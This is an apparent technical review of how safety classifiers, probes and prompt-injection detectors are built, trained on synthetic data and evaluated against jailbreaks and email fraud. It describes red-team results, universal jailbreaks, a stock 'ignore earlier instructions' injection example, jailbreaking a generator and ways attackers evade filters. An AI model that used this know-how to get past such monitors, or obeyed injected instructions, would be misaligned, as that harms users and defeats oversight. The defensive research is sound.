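The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Anthropic again paid people to attack the system, this time by trying to get answers to eight questions. It counted a serious failure when one method got more than five of them answered in at least half the usual detail.

| System | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
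|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The failure rate halved with the exchange classifier, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. The argument for the new design therefore depends as much on its logic as on this count. The time needed to find attacks also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got all eight questions answered and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

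The exchange classifier took 50 percent more compute to run, so the researchers built a cascade. A model about a third of the size screens all traffic and passes roughly 10 percent of it to the larger classifier. The small model only selects what the larger one checks, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing any requests.

Participants in the paid programme found no method that unlocked every question in full detail on the cascade, but expert red teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, though it is one of the most important facts in the paper. The paid attackers had made 569,000 queries without finding an existing weakness. When human red teaming finds nothing, the result reflects how hard the task was for those particular people, and a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

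### Probes that read the protected model

The final version replaces the first stage of the cascade with a linear probe. While the chatbot writes, it already computes activations for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w and b are the parameters the probe learns, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In an example based on an open-weight model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

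The probe learns from the same kind of synthetic conversations as the other classifiers, but with a different loss. A harmful answer often starts with a harmless paragraph, and the older loss penalises the classifier for giving that paragraph a low score. The new loss puts most of its weight on the tokens the probe scores highest, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens also prevents one odd word from triggering a refusal. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

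The probe was almost as robust as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they are more useful together. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and refusal depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

Participants found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of paid attacks. During December 2025, the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 percent for the 2025 system, but their own newer build of the paired design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before they added the exchange classifier and the probe. The clearer gain is in cost, which fell to about a thirtieth of the paired design's.

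### A detector with 435 million parameters

All of Anthropic's separate classifiers are fine-tuned language models. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a much smaller model could do similar work. They trained a 435-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a model that processes text but does not generate it, using Meta's Llama-Guard-3, which has 8 billion parameters, as the teacher.

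The researchers started with an existing labelled collection and added 100,000 harmful requests written by Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. Gemma complied with 13 percent of their requests at first, so they jailbroke it, which raised compliance to 97 percent. One model then wrote a refusal to each request, and another wrote a harmful answer. Llama-Guard-3 labelled every pair, so the labels did not depend on whether the generators had followed their instructions.

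The table gives averages over four public benchmarks. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 (the teacher) | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| DeBERTa, existing data only | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa with swapped, inserted and deleted words | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| DeBERTa with generated requests | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The small detector outperformed its teacher at about a quarter of the running cost, but it had already done so before it was trained on any generated requests. Generation raised F1 by less than 0.01 and AUPRC by 0.04, although crude word-swapping achieved half of the AUPRC increase. Most of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, and on two others the average changed very little or fell slightly. Synthetic data helped here as a supplement to a good labelled collection.

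The generator did not need to be a frontier model either. Lee and colleagues tried generators with up to 8 billion parameters, and requests from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma produced the best AUPRC. The gains shrank as the number of requests grew towards 100,000, which the researchers attributed to repetition.

The generated data made the training set more diverse but also left a gap. A program that groups similar texts found 332 clusters in the enlarged set, compared with 65 in the original, but the detector did very badly on harmful requests written in an encoded form, with an AUPRC below 0.5. Llama-Guard-3 also missed these requests, so it would probably have mislabelled them even if Gemma had written some. The researchers then trained the detector further on a mix of 25 encoded examples and the original data, and its AUPRC rose above 0.9, though with so few examples this is weak evidence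 about other encodings. Sharma and colleagues also recommend this kind of rapid patching as a complement to their classifiers.

### Paired examples for prompt injection

An assistant that reads email needs protection from prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes detectors built for such assistants. The work began with a taxonomy of 185 types of attack and dangerous output. Prompt injection and jailbreaks together form one of its seven main branches, and others cover stealing information and misusing tools.

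Each definition was given to 74 open-weight models, which were asked to write pairs of examples, one malicious and the other a harmless hard negative in similar words. For example, an injected command to ignore earlier instructions might be paired with a user's request to forget the last question and start on something else.

A separate model then labelled every example without relying on the generator's label, and the researchers discarded any example on which the two labels disagreed. They used some of the surviving attacks as seeds for a second round, balanced the results across generators, and translated the set into 132 other languages. Finally, a larger model checked all the labels again. About 935,000 examples of user requests and 274,000 of model outputs remained.

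Li and colleagues used the data to fine-tune four language models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each model can write out its reasoning, which takes several seconds, or use classification "heads", small networks that compute scores from the model's internal summary of the text in about 50 milliseconds.

On the researchers' own test of user requests, the heads on the largest model had an F1 of 96 percent. This fell to 91 percent on examples adapted from five public collections. Two thirds of those examples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 81 percent, only 10 points lower. The published precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 37 percent of the harmless examples from the public collections, compared with 5 percent on the researchers' own test.

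The true rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower than 37 percent. The harmless examples in the outside test came from collections of attacks and were labelled harmless only by a majority vote of seven models, so many must have been borderline and some may have been mislabelled. All 3,435 examples also came from translating just 562 originals. Still, one would expect such a gap between the two tests if the detector had partly learned what its own team's generated data look like. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be inflated because they built the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three tests.

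The outside test is also easier than real use because the researchers removed injected instructions from the documents and tool outputs that hid them, and tested the instructions alone. The accounts assistant would receive such an instruction in the middle of a long email about invoices. The detectors also check only one message at a time, so they cannot recognise an attack that builds up over a conversation.

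The imagined team's hardest negatives would be ordinary emails, because they are full of instructions. A supplier who writes "please forward this to whoever handles payments" is addressing a person, but the assistant may read it instead. The team would need many such emails in its harmless class, preferably real ones. It would also need attacks in which the injected sentence appears within genuine business correspondence.

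### How small these detectors are

All these detectors are narrow, but only some are small. The classifiers in Anthropic's first system were fine-tuned from the same model they protected. Those in the second system came from a smaller commercial model that few companies could run themselves, and an even smaller model would have missed more attacks.

DeBERTa is already small, but Lee and colleagues also trained versions with as few as 71 million parameters. AUPRC fell from 0.836 for the largest version to 0.795 with 142 million parameters and 0.759 with 71 million. The 142-million-parameter version still outperformed the 8-billion-parameter teacher on these benchmarks. This is the closest match to the detector the imagined team wants for its mail server.

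The heads in *SingGuard-NSFA* are tiny, but each needs a language model underneath it, which doesn't have to be one the researchers built. Li and colleagues attached heads to an unaltered Llama-Guard-3 and trained only the heads on their synthetic data. This raised its F1 on their test of user requests from 68 to 85 percent. A company that already runs such a model could therefore add a new detector at very little cost.

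Anthropic's probe is even smaller, and it adds almost no computation because it reads activations the chatbot has already computed. A company that rents its assistant from a provider normally cannot see those activations, so only the provider, or someone running an open-weight model, can use a probe. The probe's weights fit one model's activations, much as Phantomware's synthetic embeddings fit one version of MalConv, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the model changes. The developer can reuse the synthetic conversations for this, which may be the best reason to keep them.

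## Testing the detector and keeping it current

When many of the generated attacks are variants of the same real one, a detector's score on a random sample of them is weak evidence of how well it will catch real attacks. The easiest test is to set aside a random fifth of the data, train on the rest and count the mistakes on the part set aside. For the imagined team, that part would include 4,000 of the 20,000 generated frauds. The generator wrote 400 variants of each real fraud, so a random split would put about 320 of them in training and 80 in the test. The detector would probably do very well, because it would have trained on hundreds of variants of every fraud in the test.

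### Near-duplicates on both sides

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured this effect on companies' purchasing records, which often repeat. In 24 comparisons of classifiers that learn from wording, a random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points compared with a split that kept identical items together. On one collection, a small language model was right 43.8 percent of the time with a random split, 40.4 percent when identical items stayed together and 32.6 percent when the training and test data came from different suppliers. Keeping identical items together removed only part of the overstatement, because similar items and familiar brand names still appeared on both sides of the split.

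Templates cause a similar problem. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a test collection whose makers had enlarged it by wrapping existing examples in standard text. Adding the wrapped copies to the distinct, unwrapped texts raised the share of attacks the defence caught from 85.8 to 94.8 percent and lowered its false-positive rate from 21.1 to 11.7 percent. Because attacks and harmless texts had different wrappers, a rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.8 percent of attacks with no false alarms.

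The remedy is to split the seeds before generating anything. The imagined team could use 40 of its real frauds to generate training data and the other 10 to generate test data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for prompt-injection detectors, follows this rule by keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of an example on the same side of the split. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which generates legal messages in Portuguese, also divides the templates, key phrases and invented organisations between training and test, so no test message reuses any from training.

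Checking for similar wording afterwards is less reliable. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports no near-duplicates between its training and test attacks, and about 80 percent of the four-word sequences in the test attacks were new. Yet both sets used the same attack templates by design, with different text around them.

### A ladder of tests

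Even a clean train-test split tests the detector only on more text from the same generator. Other tests come progressively closer to the conditions on the mail server.

| Test | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New random sample from the same generator | Has the detector done more than memorise its examples? | Attacks unlike those in the training set |
| Held-out attack type | Can it catch a type it never trained on? | Whether it relies on the generator's style |
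| Held-out generator | Can it catch attacks by a model that supplied no training data? | Whether criminals write like any of these models |
| Real attacks | Does it catch what criminals have already sent? | Attacks that appear later |
| Later real attacks | How quickly does it go out of date? | Attackers who study the detector |
| People paid to defeat it | Can a determined person get past it? | Attackers with more time or better tools |

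The first three tests are easy to run because a model can write the attacks. Poor performance on any of them is a good reason to fix the detector before going further, but the later tests are still necessary if it does well. Later tests also aren't always harder than earlier ones. For example, a detector might catch crude phishing from ten years ago but miss fluent phishing from an unfamiliar generator.

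*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) avoids synthetic test prompts, partly because researchers who write a test may build in their own assumptions about how attackers phrase things. But real attacks are scarce, and the imagined team has only 50 real frauds, which it also wants to use for training. It could train five trial detectors, each time holding back a different 10 frauds and all their variants, so that each real fraud is tested once on a detector that hasn't trained on it or its variants. It could then train the final detector on everything.

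To test a detector on later attacks, the team has to split its data by date, as Unit 42 did when it tested its detector on malicious scripts newer than any of its seeds. A random split would put some of the later attacks in the training data.

Paid attackers adapt after each failure, as Anthropic's did. Fomin, whose work on held-out datasets appears below, cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences. A small company could offer a security firm a bonus for every fraudulent email that reaches an inbox.

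### Holding out whole families of attack

Iyer (2026), in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, tested detectors on attack types missing from their training data. The attacks targeted AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment software. Iyer simulated 2,500 records of agents at work, half of them malicious, and sorted the attacks into five families. Iyer trained each detector without one family, then tested whether it could recognise attacks from that family.

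The detectors were tiny, with 74,000 to 140,000 parameters, and read a sequence of tags instead of the full record. The "conversational" version had 26 tags, including ones for suspicious phrases, refusals and types of tool. The "structural" version had nine, which recorded only the order of steps, such as the user writing, the agent calling a tool and the tool returning a result. A third version combined the two.

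The results are AUC scores (also called AUROC), which measure how often an attack scores higher than a harmless record. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.3, and two harmless records score 0.4 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Family left out of training | Conversational | Structural | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (persuasion) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
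| Prompt injection | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Data theft | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Tool hijacking | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Uncategorised attacks | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| None | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With conversational tags, detection carried over moderately well to attacks that depend on language, but failed for attacks that depend on how the agent uses its tools. The AUC for hijacking was 0.39, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. In pairs of one hijacked and one harmless record, the detector rated the hijacked record as safer 61 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold, the usual response to missed attacks, would tend to add false alarms faster than it caught hijackings. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC for hijacking to 0.61 but ruin detection of persuasion, and a team could not know which scores to reverse until it had seen the new attack.

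The detector may have learned to look for suspicious phrases, which the hijacked records contained less often than some harmless records did. Iyer suggests instead that it had learned to treat familiar patterns as safe. That seems less likely given the results, because the detector should then have flagged unfamiliar attacks.

The structural results look much better, but the simulation may explain much of the improvement. The nine tags don't record which tool the agent used or where it sent the money, so a payment to a supplier and one to a fraudster can produce the same sequence. A score of 0.97 suggests that the simulated attacks differed from harmless work in the number or order of steps, and real attackers could imitate the harmless pattern. Iyer acknowledges that attackers might split up or pad their actions, and that the method needs testing on real records. The failures are more convincing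 than the successes, because they show that a detector can do well on familiar attacks and worse than chance on a new family of attacks.

### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out entire datasets instead of attack types. Fomin trained linear probes on a Llama model's activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, which covered harmless prompts, jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after training on the other 17. For three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

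Some results were much worse than the average. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of ordinary Enron business email if it had trained on other Enron email, and 17.4 percent if it had not. A company that buys a detector trained on other firms' email could see a similar increase in false positives. Results also varied by model. On one collection of attacks against agents, a probe on Llama caught 98.9 percent and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

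Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6 percent of the time. But removing the 14 shortcuts that Fomin had identified hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features took their place. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, so a team may be able to measure this weakness long before it can fix it.

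The same test works for generated data if the team treats each combination of generator and instructions as a dataset. The team should choose the detector's threshold before the test, since AUC measures only ranking and Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Gate AI fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and checks whether it still works on the dataset left out.

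### How many test attacks are enough

Suppose a detector catches every attack in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A detector that catches all of 300 attacks could still have a miss rate of 1 percent, while one tested only on the team's 50 real frauds could catch them all and still have a miss rate of about 6 percent.

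The same rule applies to false alarms. The team needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 for most of its alarms to be real. To support a claim that the detector meets that rate, the team would have to run it on 60,000 harmless emails without a false alarm. The team has plenty of harmless email for this test.

Small categories can make an overall score misleading. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* caught 99.4 percent of clearly malicious instructions but recognised only one of six examples in a borderline "suspicious" class. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate in the suspicious class runs from 3 to 56 percent, so six examples are too few to tell how well the detector recognises such instructions.

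The formula also assumes that the test attacks are independent, which near-duplicates are not. If the detector catches one polite email about an audit and new bank details, it will probably catch 29 rewordings of it, and they add little evidence. Suppose the team tests 300 variants of 10 real frauds and catches them all. A rough correction for such groups is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

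where m is the number of variants per seed and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 1, the 300 emails count as 10 and the upper bound on the miss rate is 26 percent. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 19 and the bound is 14 percent. A test without misses gives no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count seeds.

Whether test prompts count as independent examples depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one public set of jailbreaks all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the characters added at the end. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests. The new set is a far better test of whether a detector works across different subjects, but all 850 prompts use the same attack method, so they count as only one example when testing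 whether it works across methods.

### From one observed attack to a thousand

An attack will eventually get past the detector. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes preparing for this instead of trying to build an unbeatable filter. The developer watches for new jailbreaks, has a language model write variants of each one, and retrains the filter on those variants.

The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and let the defender see as few as one successful example of each. A Llama model summarised how the example worked, then wrote versions of it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Of the five uses of this material that the researchers compared, which included automatically written text-matching rules, fine-tuning the filter Llama Guard 2 worked best. Averaged over three chatbots, it cut the success rate of further attacks by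 a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies and more than 15 when they used altered versions.

Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time. With variants in a training set of the same size, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. A stronger generator also helped the fine-tuned filter, though not consistently.

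These results are impressive, but the altered versions were close variants of attacks the defender had seen. One of them, for example, replaced one code with another. The experiment was therefore an easier test than a held-out attack type would have been, and nobody adapted their attacks to the retrained filter. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues note that the filter had trained on requests from the same collection they used to measure those refusals.

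The approach also assumes that the defender notices the first successful attacks and can tolerate the damage they do. It suits the imagined team if the accounts department usually catches a fraud before paying, but it is much less suitable for a chemical weapons filter, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Automating the response

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to make a detector that identifies new attacks by itself. Their 137-million-parameter detector measures how far each prompt lies from the average safe and the average unsafe training example. A prompt beyond a set distance triggers an update to a small part of the model. In their tests, the detector needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, and the slowest case took 38.

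However, checking for unusual prompts can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in plain language. AdaptiveGuard never triggered an update, and its F1 scores were 19 percent on one kind and 70 percent on the other.

Ming and colleagues describe a more elaborate successor, which has updated the commercial filter of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. People still confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. Using three models adds variety and makes the system less dependent on any one model that might refuse. Automated checks reject bad samples, and the system retrains a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. A round takes 16 to 24 hours,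 including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process.

The system keeps every sample that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones. This selection matters because a filter can both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Before its update, Sangfor's filter caught only 43 percent of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play. Adding only attacks to the training data would probably have made it block even more harmless role-play.

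In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats with no human help beyond confirming the threats. The exception was an attack in a language that has few online resources and that the generators wrote poorly. These are the company's own figures, but the tests used real customer traffic, plus some harmless cases that staff supplied. The filter also did well on three jailbreaks reproduced from other researchers' work. The rule for releasing an update depends on F1, though, and the filter still wrongly flagged 1.5 to 1.7 percent of harmless items in the gambling and role-play tests after it was updated for them. At a realistic base rate of attacks, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones.

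### Rewarding a generator for hard examples

A team can also use a form of adversarial training to look for weaknesses before attackers do. The team trains a generator to write examples that the detector gets wrong, trains the detector on those examples, and then repeats both steps to look for new weaknesses.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, tried this at Apple with a 300-million-parameter detector. They first picked out training examples that the detector found difficult, discarding the hardest fifth as probable labelling errors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on the remaining difficult ones, and trained the detector on 10,000 new examples from it. In a second version, reinforcement learning rewarded the generator according to the detector's error:

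reward = −ln(probability that the detector gives to the intended label)

If the detector gives a generated attack a 90 percent probability of being an attack, the reward is 0.1, and if it gives 10 percent, the reward is 2.3. But if the generator writes a harmless thank-you note instead of the attack it was meant to write, and the detector correctly gives it a 1 percent probability, the reward is 4.6. The generator therefore gets the highest reward for text that doesn't match its label. When Ilin and colleagues read the output, they found unsafe text labelled safe and safe text labelled unsafe.

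The table shows the results on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot.

| Detector | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After examples from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second rewarded round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator raised the detector's AUPRC, which means the detector ranked requests better, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1. Fine-tuning also raised F1 on three other collections. Rewarding the generator did not help on ToxicChat, and a second round lowered both AUPRC and F1.

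Some of these problems have plausible fixes. A separate judge could check each label before the generator receives a reward. Ilin and colleagues also limited how far the generator could drift from its starting point, because it collapsed into repeated symbols and fragments when the limits were looser. They warn that a poorly trained detector lets the generator earn rewards with trivial examples, and the detector then overfits to them.

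A more basic risk is that the detector learns to resist only one particular attacker. The generator can only try attacks that it can write, and once it finds a weakness, it is likely to keep using it. If it never produces salary redirection attacks, the detector may still miss them after many rounds of training, even as its training score improves. After each round, the team should test the detector on real attacks and on attacks from another generator, and stop training when those results stop improving. The team should also keep some easy examples in the training data. In Sangfor's system, training on difficult samples alone lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points compared with the chosen mixture, though the difficult set was also smaller.

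### Forgetting old attacks

Retraining a detector on the newest attack can make it worse at detecting older ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. Sangfor's system avoids this by training a fresh copy of the original base model each time, on all the samples it has kept from every round. It releases an update only if F1 is at least 95 percent on the new threat and has not dropped by more than five points on any earlier one. The table gives F1 for six threats in the order the system encountered them.

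| Threat | Before any update | After its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73% | 97% | 96% |
| Misinformation about territory | 22% | 99% | 99% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61% | 99% | 99% |
| Help with gambling | 52% | 99% | 98% |
| Role-play | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Mathematical notation | 58% | 97% | 97% |

Scores on six general benchmarks also stayed level or rose slightly. This is good evidence that keeping the old data works, at least over a few months. Starting afresh also means that a bad update doesn't affect the next version.

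*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate detector for each new threat and leaving the existing ones unchanged. A router, another small model, selects the detector that checks each item. Adding a detector cannot make the old ones worse at detecting their own threats, but the router can send an attack to the wrong detector. For the imagined team, which faces few types of fraud and has a small classifier, retraining that classifier on all the data is simpler.

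### Training on synthetic data again and again

Old synthetic data does little harm if the team keeps adding real attacks, but using one round's output as the seeds for the next can eliminate rare attack types. Suppose salary redirection makes up 1 percent of the generated emails, and the team picks 100 of them at random as new seeds. There is a 37 percent chance that none involves salary redirection, and the type may then disappear from every later round. Fine-tuning a generator on its own output can similarly make its output less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

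A small detector can make the data less varied, as a judge model can, if the team collects only the emails that the detector flags. Ming and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier system, which relied on another classifier to find gaps and so could not find any that the system and the classifier shared. Retraining a small detector cannot reduce the variety of what the generator writes, because the detector doesn't write anything.

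The team can prevent most of this by generating from real seeds each time, recording which seed and model produced each email, and never letting generated emails replace the real ones. It should also keep the real test set out of every round. *PIDS-Bench* publishes digital fingerprints of its test files so anyone can detect later changes. A test also loses value if the team keeps adjusting the detector to improve the score, so the team should hold back some newer attacks for a final check.

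### Knowing when to retrain

The clearest signal is an attack that got through and was reported by an employee, a customer or the bank. Reading random unflagged emails rarely turns up missed attacks. With 1,000 attacks in a million emails and 95 percent recall, an analyst would have to read about 20,000 unflagged emails to find one. Reading emails that scored just below the threshold should find more, but it won't reveal attacks that scored very low.

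Changes in the traffic give another signal. Sangfor's system compares each conversation with the ten most similar training examples and marks it as unfamiliar if its average distance from them exceeds that of 99 percent of the training data. On a million emails a day, a threshold like this would mark about 10,000 even if the traffic had not changed. The system therefore groups similar items and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30. This can catch mass campaigns but would miss a fraud sent to three people in the accounts department.

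A sudden rise in quarantined emails that staff release as harmless is also a reason to retrain, with more harmless examples. A new version of a popular chatbot is another reason, since it may change how both employees and criminals write. The team could also retrain every few months, though Kanchi and colleagues' malware experiment suggests that a few dozen newly labeled examples help little unless the team also generates variations of them.

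None of these signals should start retraining without a person's approval. An attacker could try to manipulate what the next version learns by sending hundreds of odd but harmless emails or reporting genuine invoices as fraud. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation in Sangfor's otherwise automated system partly for this reason.

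## Attackers who use the same model family

Fraudsters might write their emails with the same model that wrote the imagined team's 20,000 synthetic frauds, or with another model from its family, such as a smaller or newer version. The detector could then be better or worse at catching those emails, depending on how the fraudsters use the model.

Language models produce similar text for similar requests, so a fraudster who prompts one in an ordinary way and sends the output unedited is sending the kind of email the detector trained on. This helps the team even if it has never seen that fraudster's messages.

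But the team collected only a small part of what its generator can write. If the fraudster gets the model to write an attack outside that part, the detector may miss it. A shared blind spot is an attack that the detector misses because its generator never supplied it, even though an attacker can get it from the same model family.

### Reaching what the team did not sample

Attackers can reach a shared blind spot by getting past the model's refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who gave Gemini a false professional role so that it would help them look for software flaws. If the team's generator refused to write the most harmful types of fraud, the detector's training set lacks those types, and a fraudster who gets past the refusals can obtain the emails that the detector is least trained to recognize.

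Attackers can also supply a model with human knowledge. The same report describes attackers who experimented with an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that contained more than 85,000 real cases of software flaws. Anybody could use the model, but its answers drew on material that a defender's requests would probably not have included. A payment fraudster could similarly give a model correspondence stolen from a supplier.

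Attackers can also generate many attempts and keep the ones that work. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that its exploits worked. APT45 was selecting exploits that worked, but a fraudster could use the same method to select emails that get past a filter.

A fraudster could write the missing email with a different model, or with no model at all, so the gap does not come from using the same family. But when the fraudster does use the same family, the team can look for the gap too, because it has access to a model that can write the attack. The team can apply for vetted access, put incident reports into its prompts and test thousands of drafts on its own detector. Shared blind spots are therefore probably easier to close than gaps that no available model can fill. However, the team has to find all of them, because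 a fraudster can succeed with just one.

### An average and an attacker who can choose

Suppose 70 percent of the attacks on the company come from the generator's family and the detector misses 1 percent of those. The other 30 percent come from other families, and the detector misses 12 percent of them. These figures are invented. The overall miss rate is

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 12% = 0.7% + 3.6% = 4.3%

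Out of 1,000 malicious emails, 43 get through, and 36 of the 43 come from other families.

The average is useful for estimating how many frauds the accounts department will see next week, as long as the fraudsters keep using the same models. It understates the risk from a fraudster who can choose a model. That person would switch to another family, where the detector misses 12 percent of emails, nearly three times the average. The fraudster doesn't need to know which generator the team used, since trying two or three models would probably be enough. If every attacker switched, 120 of the 1,000 emails would get through, even with the same detector. The team should therefore report the miss rate for each family as well as the average.

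Even 12 percent assumes that the fraudster sends the first email the model writes. Suppose instead that the fraudster writes 50 drafts, and the detector has 95 percent recall on drafts of this kind. If the results are independent, the chance that the detector misses at least one is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Drafts from one model are rarely independent. If the 50 drafts are ten ideas, each worded five ways, and the detector gives the same verdict on every wording of an idea, the chance that at least one draft evades it falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If all 50 are wordings of a single idea, the chance is 5 percent. The repetition that makes synthetic training sets narrow also limits attackers who rely on a model's default output.

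The fraudster also has to find out which drafts the detector misses. If the company uses a commercial filter that the fraudster can also buy, the fraudster can test all 50 drafts in private and send one that passes. Otherwise, the fraudster has to test them by sending them to the company, where the detector would flag about 47 or 48 and probably alert the team. A fraudster with the same generator might also produce a similar training set, train an imitation of the detector and test drafts on the imitation. It would be less accurate if the team had trained the detector partly on private emails, which is another reason to keep real data in the training set.

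A draft that gets past the detector may still work poorly as fraud. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the phishing emails that the best detectors missed were less likely to make an explicit request. If an email passes because it asks for nothing, the fraudster has to send another one with the request, which the detector may catch.

### A guard trained on attacks by Claude models

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) trained a small detector on attacks written by one model family and tested it on attacks from two others. The attacks were prompt injections against AI agents that use business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model wrote text for an attacker to leave in an email, a calendar invitation or a customer record, where an agent would read it during a legitimate task. The text was meant to make the agent send something to the wrong person, change the content of a message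 or pass on a malicious link.

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all 660 attacks in the training set, which also had 3,070 harmless examples. The detector was a version of DeBERTa with 142 million parameters.

| Attacks written by | In the training data? | Attacks tested | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Sonnet | Yes | 133 | 99.2% | 97.7–100% |
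| Gemini-3-flash | No | 90 | 90.0% | 83.3–95.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 269 | 85.5% | 81.4–89.6% |

Dingeto and Leeney call this drop in recall modest, but it is a large relative increase in missed attacks, from 0.8 percent to 10 percent for Gemini and 14.5 percent for GPT. The 0.8 percent is one miss among 133 attacks, so the true rate could be several times higher, but that would not explain the whole increase.

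The comparison is imperfect because the tests differ in more than which model wrote the attacks. The Claude attacks came from four services that the researchers had left out of training, while the GPT and Gemini attacks came from all 24 services, including those in the training set, which should have made them easier to catch. The detector missed only one Claude attack, and attacks of that type made up a smaller share of the GPT and Gemini tests. Changing the generator may therefore have reduced recall by more than the table shows. The intervals are also probably too narrow, since the 269 GPT attacks came from only 96 scenarios.

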